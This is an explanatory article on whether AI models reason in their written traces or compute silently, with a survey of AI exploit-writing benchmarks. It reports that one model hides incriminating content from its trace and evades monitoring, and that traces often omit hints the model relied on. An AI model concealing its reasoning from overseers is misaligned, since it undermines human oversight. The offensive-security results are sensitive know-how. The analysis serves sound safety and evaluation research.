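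A factor of two is small compared with what looping makes possible, but Redwood Research points out that the depth of open models has grown so slowly that doubling it by looping would equal years of ordinary growth. So Pachocki's statement is reassuring about extreme looping, but it doesn't rule out a meaningful change in what each forward pass can compute.

### What OpenAI has published since

Pachocki said OpenAI would share more details of Astra's architecture, according to Kahn. The closest thing to appear so far is *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and 14 colleagues, November 2026), which examines what makes written reasoning less useful for oversight. It reports that "some architectural changes" improve reasoning without a written trace, but its summary doesn't name the changes. According to a Russian-language article in Inc. Russia,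 the study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

The finding is in slight tension with Pachocki's September post, in which he wrote that monitoring was becoming harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". They can both be true, since the study also links reasoning without a trace to better pretraining, and the trend could continue even if OpenAI never changed its architecture again. But OpenAI has now said publicly that architecture affects how much a model can work out before it writes anything.

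Later in November, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence. Zvi recounts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki proposed comparing developers' base models by log-perplexity, and that OpenAI released its own values for models up to GPT-6.2. Log-perplexity is the average of the pretraining penalty −log p over a text that the model hasn't trained on. Pachocki wrote that a model with a value of about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base model on the same text and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. With natural logarithms, 0.76 and 0.819 correspond to typical probabilities of 47 and 44 per cent for the true next token.

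OpenAI still measures the progress of its pretraining by log-perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token. This measure can't be used to tell whether a model loops, because looped and ordinary models both assign probabilities to the next token. GPT-5.2 scored little better on it than GPT-4, although almost three years separate them. Zvi infers that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models, but he notes that the models may divide text into tokens differently, which could distort the comparison.

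OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol since the original Astra. Zvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI calls them the most capable models it has released for cybersecurity. Pachocki's September statement covered the frontier models OpenAI had at the time, so it doesn't necessarily apply to these.

### More computation per token, or more tokens

Looping and reasoning traces both give a model more computation before it answers. Looping runs the model's blocks more than once for each token, and a trace adds tokens. A looped model can also write a trace, and the two effects multiply. If a model with 22 blocks writes 1,000 tokens before its answer, a result can build up over up to 22,000 successive block applications. If the model runs its blocks twice for each token, the total rises to 44,000.

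The same total can also come from 500 tokens with two passes, but the two models wouldn't necessarily do the same work. A looped model carries its whole internal state from one pass to the next, whereas the only new input to the first layer between tokens is the token the software has just drawn. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that choice carries at most about 17 bits of information. The model can still use stored results for earlier tokens, but it can only carry a result from its last layer back to its first by expressing it in the tokens it generates.

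A trace has the advantage that it can keep growing, so a model that writes one can spend 100 tokens on an easy problem and 100,000 on a hard one. Nanbeige always makes two passes, so its depth is still fixed, and the theoretical limit on a single pass still applies, though at a greater depth. Some looped models can also vary their number of passes, as Geiping and colleagues showed, but Pachocki's statement suggests that Astra does so only within narrow bounds, if at all.

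Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons not to drop the trace and have the model loop until it solves the problem. On a fixed budget, each extra pass leaves less computation for further tokens, so at some point the money is better spent on writing. The bigger obstacle is training. Models learn to use written working partly from text in which people work through problems, but no comparable collection of useful internal states exists. Developers would have to find another way to teach a model to think through hundreds of passes without writing.

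### Whether anything replaces next-token prediction

Some experimental designs depart further from ordinary language models than looping does. Meta's COCONUT feeds internal states back into the model in place of written reasoning steps. By Redwood Research's measure, a run that writes its reasoning as text has the same depth as a single forward pass, because every longer chain of computation goes through readable tokens. COCONUT's depth is the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of unwritten steps. For the 120-layer example above, 1,000 such steps would give a depth of more than 11 million. Such a model would fit the idea of reasoning without next-token prediction much better than Astra does, at least until it started writing its answer.

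The full-bandwidth transformer, from August 2026, still produces its output one token at a time, but it combines each token with the final internal state from the previous step before starting the next pass. Raschka reports that a version with 1 billion parameters wrote shorter traces on a mathematics test without losing accuracy, though the traces were no longer shorter after further training to follow instructions.

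There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has released a model of either kind. Pachocki's limit on depth would rule out long chains of unwritten steps in Astra if he counted those steps as depth. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay published three days after Astra's release, Pachocki describes the early work on reasoning models as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought". He is describing further training of a next-token predictor. There is less public evidence about Mythos Preview, but even the speculative looping theory concerns only how much the network computes before each token. Nothing public about either model shows an architecture that replaces next-token prediction.

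## Whether the written trace does the work

A model that produces text one token at a time could still work out most of an answer inside the network and write the trace as commentary. In Quanta Magazine, Pavlus admits to "intellectual whiplash" after researchers at Apple credibly called the reasoning of such models an illusion and reasoning models soon afterwards won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The medals show that the models can solve hard problems, but not what their written traces contribute.

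Three questions about a trace can have different answers: whether writing it raises the model's success rate, whether its particular words matter, and whether it describes what the network computed. In the earlier puzzle about two numbers, writing about 6 and 7 could help a model reach 4 and 9 even if the network was doing something quite unlike trial and error. Researchers try to separate these questions by changing, cutting or replacing the text and checking whether the model's answer changes.

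### Steps that barely affect the answer

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each step of a trace affects the final answer. The researchers, mainly at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, have since added models from 2026. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, added the words "The final result is" to make the model answer on the spot, and recorded how far the probability of its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too, because a step can look useless when the earlier ones already give the answer away. The score is the average of the two effects, ignoring their direction:

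score = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps changed|)

Suppose changing a step lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.94 in the first test and from 0.60 to 0.20 in the second. The score is then (0.01 + 0.40) / 2, or 0.205. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning that changing it moves the probability by an average of half a percentage point or less.

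On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60 per cent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative by this definition, compared with about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. In some of these steps, the model checked its own work. In one test, the researchers corrupted the earlier steps but left a correct check in place, and models often still gave the wrong answer. By adjusting the network's internal state while it processed the check, the researchers could recover the right answer in up to about 51 per cent of these cases. The network could therefore use at least some checks that normally did not affect its answer.

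Other steps mattered a great deal. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when the researchers deleted the lower-scoring half of its steps, but quickly lost accuracy when they deleted the highest-scoring ones. They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened traces. Its average trace on MATH became a third shorter, falling from 732 to 488 tokens, though the paper calls this a 66 per cent reduction. Its accuracy stayed at 88 per cent.

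The word "decorative" overstates what the test shows. The model has to answer immediately after the changed step, so the test misses any effect the step would have had on what the model wrote next. In the number puzzle, changing the failed product from 42 to 43 would hardly affect an immediate answer, but the failure is the reason to go on and try 5 and 8. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss some causal pathways.

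*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimates the value of each step in a trace by running the model repeatedly from different points in it. The paper argues that steps should matter less on easier problems, where reasoning is largely superfluous. A high share of decorative steps on MATH may therefore partly reflect how easy MATH has become for these models.

### Cutting traces short and passing them on

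Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, tested whole stretches of a trace instead of single steps. They gave five open models (three from the Qwen3 family and the two GPT-OSS models) multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, which has 198 hard science questions with four options each, and MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions with up to ten options. They then cut each trace after 10 per cent of its tokens, 20 per cent and so on, and gave each shortened trace back to the model with an instruction to answer at once.

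With no trace, the models got 31 to 42 per cent of the GPQA questions right. With the full trace they got 49 to 73 per cent. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose from 40–50 per cent to 61–79 per cent. To find out whether the words mattered or only the amount of text, the researchers replaced each trace with other text of the same length:

| Text given to the model | Change in accuracy compared with no trace |
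|---|---|
| Its own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 points |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 points |
| A trace for a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 points |
| Its own trace with the tokens shuffled | +0.3 to +10.8 points |

The words in the trace clearly matter for these models. Neither extra length nor the general style of reasoning produced the gain, and most of the gain disappeared when the same tokens were in the wrong order. But a trace often states its conclusion near the end, and accuracy rose fastest over the last 40 per cent of the tokens. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model repeating an answer it has already written. If so, it would still be unclear which earlier steps led to that answer.

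Writing a trace also made some answers worse. On 7 to 11 per cent of GPQA questions, the models were right with no trace but wrong with the full one. They became more confident as the trace went on, whether or not they were right.

In another experiment, Ballon and colleagues took traces that had led one model to a wrong answer and gave the opening part of each to a second, usually stronger model. When the second model had to answer immediately after reading the first 20 per cent of a GPQA trace, it was right 21 to 34 per cent of the time, not much better than guessing among four options. When it could continue the reasoning first, it was right 43 to 68 per cent of the time. After reading 80 per cent of the trace, it was right only 26 to 50 per cent of the time even when it could continue, and it repeated the first model's mistake in 30 to 57 per cent of cases.

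If the trace only commented on an answer the model had already settled on, it wouldn't mislead another model so easily, and writing more wouldn't help so much. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also suggests that the trace affects the answer. When the reasoning model it tested got a question wrong, the model had been committed to the wrong answer from the start in only 12.4 per cent of cases. More often, the wrong answer became gradually more likely as the trace went on. But the figure was just 1 to 3 per cent for models that hadn't been trained to reason this way, so a reasoning model may be somewhat more prone to write a long defence of its first guess.

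### Looking ahead in a board game

The trace can affect the answer without working the way it appears to. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, using four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board. The game is suitable because models have probably seen much less of it in training than of chess, and because psychologists have already studied how people plan in it.

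The researchers held a tournament among 27 models and analysed 9,696 traces from the 14 models whose full traces they could read. They had GPT-5 turn each trace into a search tree. The first level contains the moves the model considered, the second the replies it expected from its opponent, the third its answers to those replies, and so on. They told GPT-5 to include only moves the trace explicitly mentioned, and they compared a sample of its trees with trees made by people.

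Models that considered more moves tended to win more. The clearest case is GPT-OSS-120B, which searched more and won more at the higher of two reasoning settings. Its weights were identical at both, so here the extra writing did raise its success. But across models, the number of first moves considered predicted winning, and once Chen and colleagues accounted for this, looking further ahead made no measurable difference. Each model's deepest line averaged between 1 and 3.5 moves, compared with 4 to 6 for people, though researchers had inferred the human figures from people's choices, not from written reasoning.

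The researchers then tested whether the models used the deeper levels at all. Suppose move A leads to a position worth 5 points, but the opponent's best reply reduces this to 1. Move B leads to a position worth 3, and the best reply reduces it to 2. A short-sighted player picks A, while a player who takes the reply into account picks B. The following formula covers both kinds of player and everything in between:

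value of a move = (1 − γ) × value right after the move + γ × value after the best reply

A is then worth 5 − 4γ and B is worth 3 − γ, so the player prefers B only if γ is above two thirds. Chen and colleagues applied the same rule at every level of the trees, valued positions by features such as two or three pieces in a row, and looked for the γ that best predicted each model's moves. The best γ was near zero for every model. When the purely short-sighted rule and the whole-tree rule made different predictions and one of them was right, the short-sighted rule was right 1,236 times and the whole-tree rule 512 times. Earlier research on people found the reverse.

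Deleting parts of the trace gave a similar picture. For three models, the researchers removed paragraphs and had the model choose again:

| What the model could read | Share of turns in which its move changed |
|---|---|
| Everything except the final decision | 0 to 2.1% |
| Also without the analysis of the largest rejected option | 0 to 1.2% |
| Also without the analysis of the chosen move | 32 to 60% |
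| With only the immediate consequences of the chosen move restored | 2.5 to 4.5% |
| With the deeper analysis restored as well | 2.1 to 3.7% |

The written analysis of a move does affect the choice, but almost all of the effect comes from the first level. The test may not isolate that level, because a paragraph about a move's immediate consequences may already reflect conclusions from looking further ahead, and restoring the paragraph would restore those conclusions too. Chen and colleagues also point out that ignoring the deeper levels may be sensible if a model often gets the position wrong several moves ahead.

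This evidence covers only one board game, and the full traces came from open models, not the strongest closed ones. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a trace full of "if I do this, then they do that" as proof of long-range planning.

### What models solve without a trace

Another way to test whether the words in a trace matter is to replace them with filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100. The filler is the same for every question, so it contains no information about the problem, but it gives the network more positions at which to compute before it answers. Like any longer text, filler allows more parallel computation but adds no layers, and unlike a written step, it never contains an intermediate result.

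In early 2024 this didn't work with commercial models. *Let’s Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered directly. Newer models often do. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on multiplying two four-digit numbers and on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations. Each model saw ten examples with answers but no working, and then had to answer immediately. These are the results for six of the models:

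| Model | Nested arithmetic, no trace | With filler | Multiplication, no trace | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |

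As the first column shows, GPT-5.5 solved practically all of the nested problems without writing anything first, whereas GPT-5.2 solved fewer than a quarter. Baherwani and colleagues don't offer the table as a ranking, since they couldn't control how each company ran its model. They also warn of selection effects in the results for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, because outsiders can't insert text into these models' replies. The 30-point gain for Opus 4.6 is therefore less reliable than the 11-point gain for Opus 4.5.

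Filler also helped much less than written reasoning did on the same problems. In one test of an open model, filler still helped when the researchers prevented the filler positions from drawing on the question. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something other than extra work on the problem.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) looked for this hidden work inside two large open models. One task used chains of equations, such as "If a is 51 and b is 2a − 21, what is 3b − 79?" The answer is 164, and the intermediate value is b = 81. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on such questions from 31 to 61 per cent, and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36 per cent.

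The researchers converted the network's internal states at the filler positions into the tokens they most resembled. When DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the middle value was among the top two numbers in 82 per cent of cases. They then replaced the stored states at those positions with states from a question that differed only in its middle value. This changed the model's answer about 35 per cent of the time, and 6 per cent of the time the model gave the answer to the other question. So the model was using the states stored at the dots, although replacing them more often disrupted the calculation than redirected it to the other question's answer.

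Neither model had gone through reinforcement learning for reasoning traces. Kimi K2.5 had, and when the researchers suppressed its normal trace, filler also raised its score on the equations, from 31 to 46 per cent. Some ability to calculate without written steps is therefore present before that training and remains after it.

### How well a trace describes the computation

When Brauer and colleagues let DeepSeek V3 write out its working on the equations, each intermediate value appeared inside the network just before the model wrote it down. For this simple task, the trace was a fair record of what the network was computing and when, though the researchers note that the comparison was visual and covered a single task.

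In other cases traces leave out something important. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models on questions that contained hints to the answer. According to Brauer and colleagues, the rate at which models mentioned a hint they had relied on was often below 20 per cent, though much higher in some settings. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* found that when a prompt contained such a hint, usually no step in the trace had much influence on the answer. Baherwani and colleagues report that Boppana and colleagues (2026) could read a model's final answer from its internal state far earlier than a monitor could detect it from the text.

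A trace that leaves out the hint can look like a complete argument to a reader. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to supervise a model by reading its traces, but we can infer little from it about how useful traces are on problems with no hint. Ballon and colleagues do not claim that the traces they studied were faithful, and those traces still raised accuracy by at least 18 points.

The public evidence on Astra is mostly about how well its reasoning can be monitored. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI had seen no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text. These findings don't show that Astra's traces contribute less to its performance. The November study by Pachocki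 and colleagues is more relevant to that question because it examined reasoning without a trace.

### Why a stronger model might write less

If a newer model solves the same problem with a shorter trace, it may be making fewer mistakes that it has to correct. Suppose a problem takes ten steps of 50 tokens each, and the model has to repeat a step whenever it gets it wrong. If half of its tries fail, it writes 1,000 tokens on average. If one in ten fails, it writes about 556. Both traces contain the same ten correct steps, and the shorter one has fewer failed tries.

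The model may instead do more of the computation inside the network and less in the trace. If it can combine two steps internally and write only every second result, it needs 250 tokens, while a model that wrote every step without mistakes would need 500. That improvement would have to come from pretraining, a deeper network or recurrent depth.

Ballon and colleagues found that shorter traces went with higher accuracy, and suggest that models write more when they are struggling. This fits the idea that a stronger model writes less on the same question because it makes fewer corrections, but doesn't establish it. They compared different questions and couldn't control for difficulty, and a hard question can cause both a long trace and a wrong answer.

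The results without traces support the other explanation, at least for short calculations. If a model had improved only by making fewer mistakes in its written steps, it would still need those steps and should do much worse without them. GPT-5.5 did almost as well on nested arithmetic without a trace. Astra's large lead in the independent test without a trace also supports this explanation. But arithmetic with seven operations is a very small problem, and a model that can do it without a trace may still need a long one for any task that takes a person hours.

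Traces can also get shorter because the model learns to leave out steps that have little effect. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on traces shortened this way, and it wrote a third less with no loss of accuracy on MATH. Developers have a commercial reason to do something similar, because long outputs are expensive. A shorter trace is therefore weak evidence for either explanation unless the test also counts corrections and measures what the model can do without writing. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and none of these experiments measures how much each contributes.

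### What exploitation adds

None of these experiments involved writing exploits. Most used mathematics or multiple-choice questions, where the model can use only the question and what it learned in training. A trace can help it calculate or recall something, but it contains no new observations of the outside world.

An agent working on an exploit also has a record of its tool results in its context. A network can't work out the result of a test it hasn't run, however much it can compute in a single pass. If the harness deleted this record, the agent would have to repeat the tests. Filler tokens couldn't replace the record. GPT-5.5's success at silent arithmetic doesn't suggest that a model could build an exploit without any text to work from.

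The model's own comments might be more useful in exploiting software than in mathematics, because the agent has to keep track of a plan over many hours and interpret confusing results. Or they might be less useful, because the tool results already contain most of what the agent needs for its next step. We can't tell which is true from the share of decorative steps on MATH.

Tools could also reduce the weaknesses found in the other experiments. A multiple-choice question gives no feedback to a model that has adopted a wrong idea from an earlier trace, but a program that doesn't crash as predicted gives the model a reason to drop the idea. A model that considers only the immediate consequences of each move may still complete a long exploit if it can test each step and return to an earlier state when one fails, which it can't do against an opponent in four-in-a-row.

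## Whether exploit ability jumped or followed a trend

Mythos Preview built 181 working Firefox exploits in a test where Opus 4.6 had built two, which looks like a new ability. Epoch AI's index of about fifteen security benchmarks shows a smaller jump, with Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of a trend that had been rising since early 2025. The two results can both be right, because a small improvement in skill can greatly increase the number of finished exploits.

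### Firefox and ExploitGym

The Firefox test grew out of a search by Opus 4.6 for flaws in version 147 of the browser, which Mozilla fixed in version 148. Anthropic then asked the model to turn these flaws into exploits that could read and write a file on the target computer. Several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000, produced two exploits. Both worked only in the test environment, which lacked some of the defences of modern browsers.

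Anthropic later made this into a benchmark. According to *Firefox 147*, a set of notes on the test, the model receives 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found, and works in a container with Firefox's JavaScript engine. Rathod (2026), summarising Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports five attempts per group, or 250 in all. That would make 181 exploits a success rate of 72 per cent. Anthropic reports that in 29 other attempts the model gained control of a register (a small storage slot in the processor) without completing an exploit.

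Rathod adds that most of the successes relied on the same two bugs. The 181 exploits therefore largely repeat a few achievements, and a model that learned to pick out the two most useful bugs could earn most of the score. The improvement is real, because Opus 4.6 had found these crashes and still almost never succeeded, but the test measures how reliably a model exploits bugs more than how many different bugs it can exploit.

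*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of software, with 898 known vulnerabilities from ordinary programs, the V8 engine and the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system). For each one, the model gets an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to build an exploit that runs code without permission. The researchers switched off standard defences for the main test, then repeated the successful tasks with them on.

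| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total | Successes with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview had ten times as many successes as Opus 4.6. The rise looks less abrupt when other models are included, because GPT-5.4 falls between the two and GPT-5.5 comes fairly close to Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on the kernel, which Wang and colleagues consider the hardest of the three areas.

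The scores also depend on persistence. Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6 but solved half as many tasks, because it often concluded early that a flaw was impossible to exploit. It averaged 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. But stopping early doesn't explain Opus 4.6's low score. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours per task, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes after two hours.

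The comparison isn't entirely even. Each model ran in a harness recommended for it. Wang and colleagues also say that Mythos Preview received adjusted instructions in an extra file, although Cheng and colleagues describe the prompts as identical. The count also excludes attempts that gained control through a flaw other than the intended one. If those attempts are counted, Mythos Preview succeeded 226 times and Opus 4.6 36 times, so the difference is about sixfold instead of tenfold.

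### ExploitBench on a shared harness

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) ran nine models in the same harness with V8's usual defences on. Each model had three attempts at each of the 41 flaws and up to 300 turns per attempt, where a turn is one round of thinking followed by one tool call. Mythos Preview gained full control on 18 flaws, meaning it could run code of its own choosing. It did so on 16 in a second version, in which the harness urged models to keep going or to wrap up. Cheng and colleagues combine the two versions and count 21 different flaws on which Mythos Preview gained full control.

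No other model gained full control in either version. In the paper, the only other success came from GPT-5.5 on a single flaw, when it ran in OpenAI's Codex harness. The turn limit makes the comparison fair in number of turns but not in cost, since an average attempt by Mythos Preview cost $204, about as much as four attempts by GPT-5.5 or seven by Opus 4.7.

### Astra's perfect score and contamination

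OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench. OpenAI gave the model five attempts at each flaw and awarded full marks if any attempt gained full control. The company warns that contamination may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to build an exploit for the 2023 flaw it was given. It then recalled a 2024 flaw that the old version of V8 also contained, and used that to gain control.

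Both flaws are among the 41 in the benchmark. ExploitBench's highest checks test whether the model has control, not which flaw it used, so remembering one good flaw could help with several tasks that run old software. Astra's perfect score therefore shows that it could take control in all 41 tasks, but not that it could exploit all 41 flaws. ExploitGym is stricter because it counts only exploits of the intended flaw.

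Lee and Brumley's defence against memorised answers blocked 429 submissions that relied on fixed values, but it can't stop a model from recalling a useful flaw in an old version of V8, as Astra did.

OpenAI responded to the problem with a newer test, which its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes as 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. The system card says these disclosures came after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Penligent, a security vendor, quotes the results from OpenAI's launch materials as 39.0 per cent for Astra and 11.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

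The drop from 100 to 39 per cent doesn't measure how much contamination helped. Since 39 per cent of 20 flaws is 7.8, the newer figure presumably averages repeated attempts, whereas the ExploitBench score takes the best of five. If Astra had a 39 per cent chance on every attempt at every flaw, it would succeed at least once in five attempts on

1 − 0.61⁵ = 92 per cent

of them. If some flaws are much harder than others, the figure would be lower. The newer flaws may also be harder on average than the old ones. Contamination might thus explain most of the drop or very little of it.

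The comparison with Sol is more useful because both models took the same test. It also shows how much the size of a jump depends on the test:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% | 1.3 |
| ExploitGym, updated version | 30.3% | 42.4% | 1.4 |
| Recent V8 flaws | 11.5% | 39.0% | 3.4 |
| Sandbox Bench | 4.5% | 45.5% | 10 |

Sol solved one of the 22 targets in Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test, and Astra solved ten. Nearly all the flaws in the test were previously unknown, so contamination is unlikely to explain the difference. But the tenfold gain is very uncertain because Sol had only one success. On ExploitBench, Sol had already scored 78.5 per cent, so Astra could score at most 1.3 times as high. The difference between the two models can therefore look like steady progress or a sudden leap, depending on the test.

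### Hardened targets

OpenAI also gave Astra a browser and an operating-system kernel and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws in them. Experts supervised but gave no ideas or directions. The harness allowed up to 64 additional agents, called subagents, to take on parts of a task. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. It exploited the kernel in less than 12 hours.

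*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is an outside assessment by the security firm Irregular, though Irregular worked with OpenAI on it. Its main test, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

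Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty ratings are a weak guide. Still, Astra seems to have made its largest gain on challenges that experts expected to be easy.

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In its browser example, a protection that would normally contain the damage was switched off. Irregular's finding seems to conflict with OpenAI's claim to have tested hardened software, but the targets differed and the scale of the attempts may have too. OpenAI's experiment shows what Astra could do in at least two cases with a great deal of computation. Outsiders can't yet check how typical those cases are, because OpenAI has withheld the product names while their makers repair the flaws.

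### Seven months ahead of the trend

Individual tests can exaggerate or hide progress, so Epoch AI combined about fifteen of them into one index of security ability and fitted a straight line to the scores of models released since early 2025. Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, about seven months before the line would have reached its score (90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the line, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

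Mythos Preview is ahead of the trend even at the low end of the interval, but its lead there is no larger than the central estimate of GPT-5.5's lead. At the high end, its lead is more than a year of progress. The index supports the claim that Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date, but how unusual is very uncertain.

Some early comparisons found almost no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI attributes this to some testers using an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and to many of the tests being too easy for both models to show a difference. The gap became clear when harder tests appeared, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which contributed much of the increase in the index.

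A single model above the trend doesn't show whether the trend has become steeper. Later models provide better evidence, which is mixed so far. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5, released in June, as only modestly better than Mythos Preview, which suggests that Mythos Preview arrived early but the trend didn't become steeper. But Astra may have advanced the frontier again. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attack scenarios, Epoch AI lists success rates of 29.2 per cent for Mythos Preview and 36.7 per cent for Mythos 5, and Irregular reports 59 per cent for Astra. These figures may come from different versions of the test, and the test covers whole attacks instead of exploit development alone.

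Anthropic's own data on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, look more like a steep trend than a jump. Anthropic measures how much money a model can steal from these contracts in a simulation. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 contracts whose exploits became public after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about 75 per cent more than the next-best model.

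For Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5, the amount has doubled every 0.7 months. Mythos Preview's 75 per cent lead is 0.8 of a doubling, or a little over half a month of progress. Cheng and colleagues therefore say that the trend has continued, though the doubling time before Opus 4.5 was 1.1 months. With only 12 contracts, however, one high-value contract can change the total a lot, and Mythos Preview led largely because it was the only model to exploit all 12.

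### How small improvements add up

The earlier ten-step example, in which a model without retries rarely finished an exploit, has a general form. If there are n steps and the model gets each one right with probability r, independently of the others, then

probability of success = rⁿ

With 20 steps, raising r from 70 to 95 per cent raises the success rate from 0.08 to 36 per cent. The table shows what happens if the improvement comes in equal instalments:

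| Reliability per step | Success over 20 steps | Expected exploits in 250 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% | 0.2 |
| 75% | 0.3% | 0.8 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 3 |
| 85% | 3.9% | 10 |
| 90% | 12% | 30 |
| 95% | 36% | 90 |

If each row were a new model, the developer would see steady gains of five points per step. Someone counting finished exploits would see almost none from the first two models and then three, ten, thirty and ninety, even though no new kind of ability appears in the table.

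This arithmetic makes the Firefox result easier to understand, but the implied improvement is still large. If both models had made 250 attempts and every exploit took 20 steps, two successes would correspond to about 79 per cent reliability per step and 181 successes to about 98 per cent. The failure rate per step would have fallen from 21 to 1.6 per cent, a factor of about 13. Assuming 10 or 50 steps instead gives a factor between 12 and 15. Calling this steady progress does not explain why Mythos Preview made so many fewer mistakes than its predecessor.

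Real exploits also don't consist of equal, independent steps. A model can retry a failed step, and choosing the wrong bug at the start can make every later step fail. Since most of the Firefox successes used the same two bugs, choosing better bugs at the start could account for part of the increase. A single count of successes isn't enough to distinguish this from better work at every step.

### What ExploitBench's tiers show

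Partial credit helps tell the explanations apart. If ability rises gradually and the scoring hides it, weaker models should get part of the way, and stronger ones should do better at every stage. If weaker models lack one necessary ability, all models should do about equally well up to the stage that requires it, and only the newest should get past that stage.

In ExploitBench, the middle stage gives the model some ability to read or change data inside the V8 sandbox, a barrier that keeps a flaw in V8 from endangering the rest of the browser. The next stage takes it beyond the sandbox. Lee and Brumley count how many of the 41 flaws each model took to each stage in at least one of three attempts:

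| Model | Reached the flaw | Triggered it | Gained a capability inside the sandbox | Gained one beyond the sandbox | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

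The results fit neither explanation perfectly. Mythos Preview did better at every stage after the first, which suggests a broad improvement rather than the gain of one missing ability. Inside the sandbox, the other models' totals are spread gradually from 0 flaws to 16, but Mythos Preview's is 35, so the progression isn't smooth even with partial credit. The gap is larger still beyond the sandbox.

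Lee and Brumley write that once Mythos Preview had a capability inside the sandbox, its chance of getting past the sandbox was "essentially 1". That is true only for the 21 flaws on which it did get past. It gained a capability inside the sandbox on 35 flaws, so it got past on 60 per cent of them. Counting individual attempts, it got past in 41 out of 99. The sandbox was thus the biggest obstacle for Mythos Preview too, though it got past far more often than the other models did.

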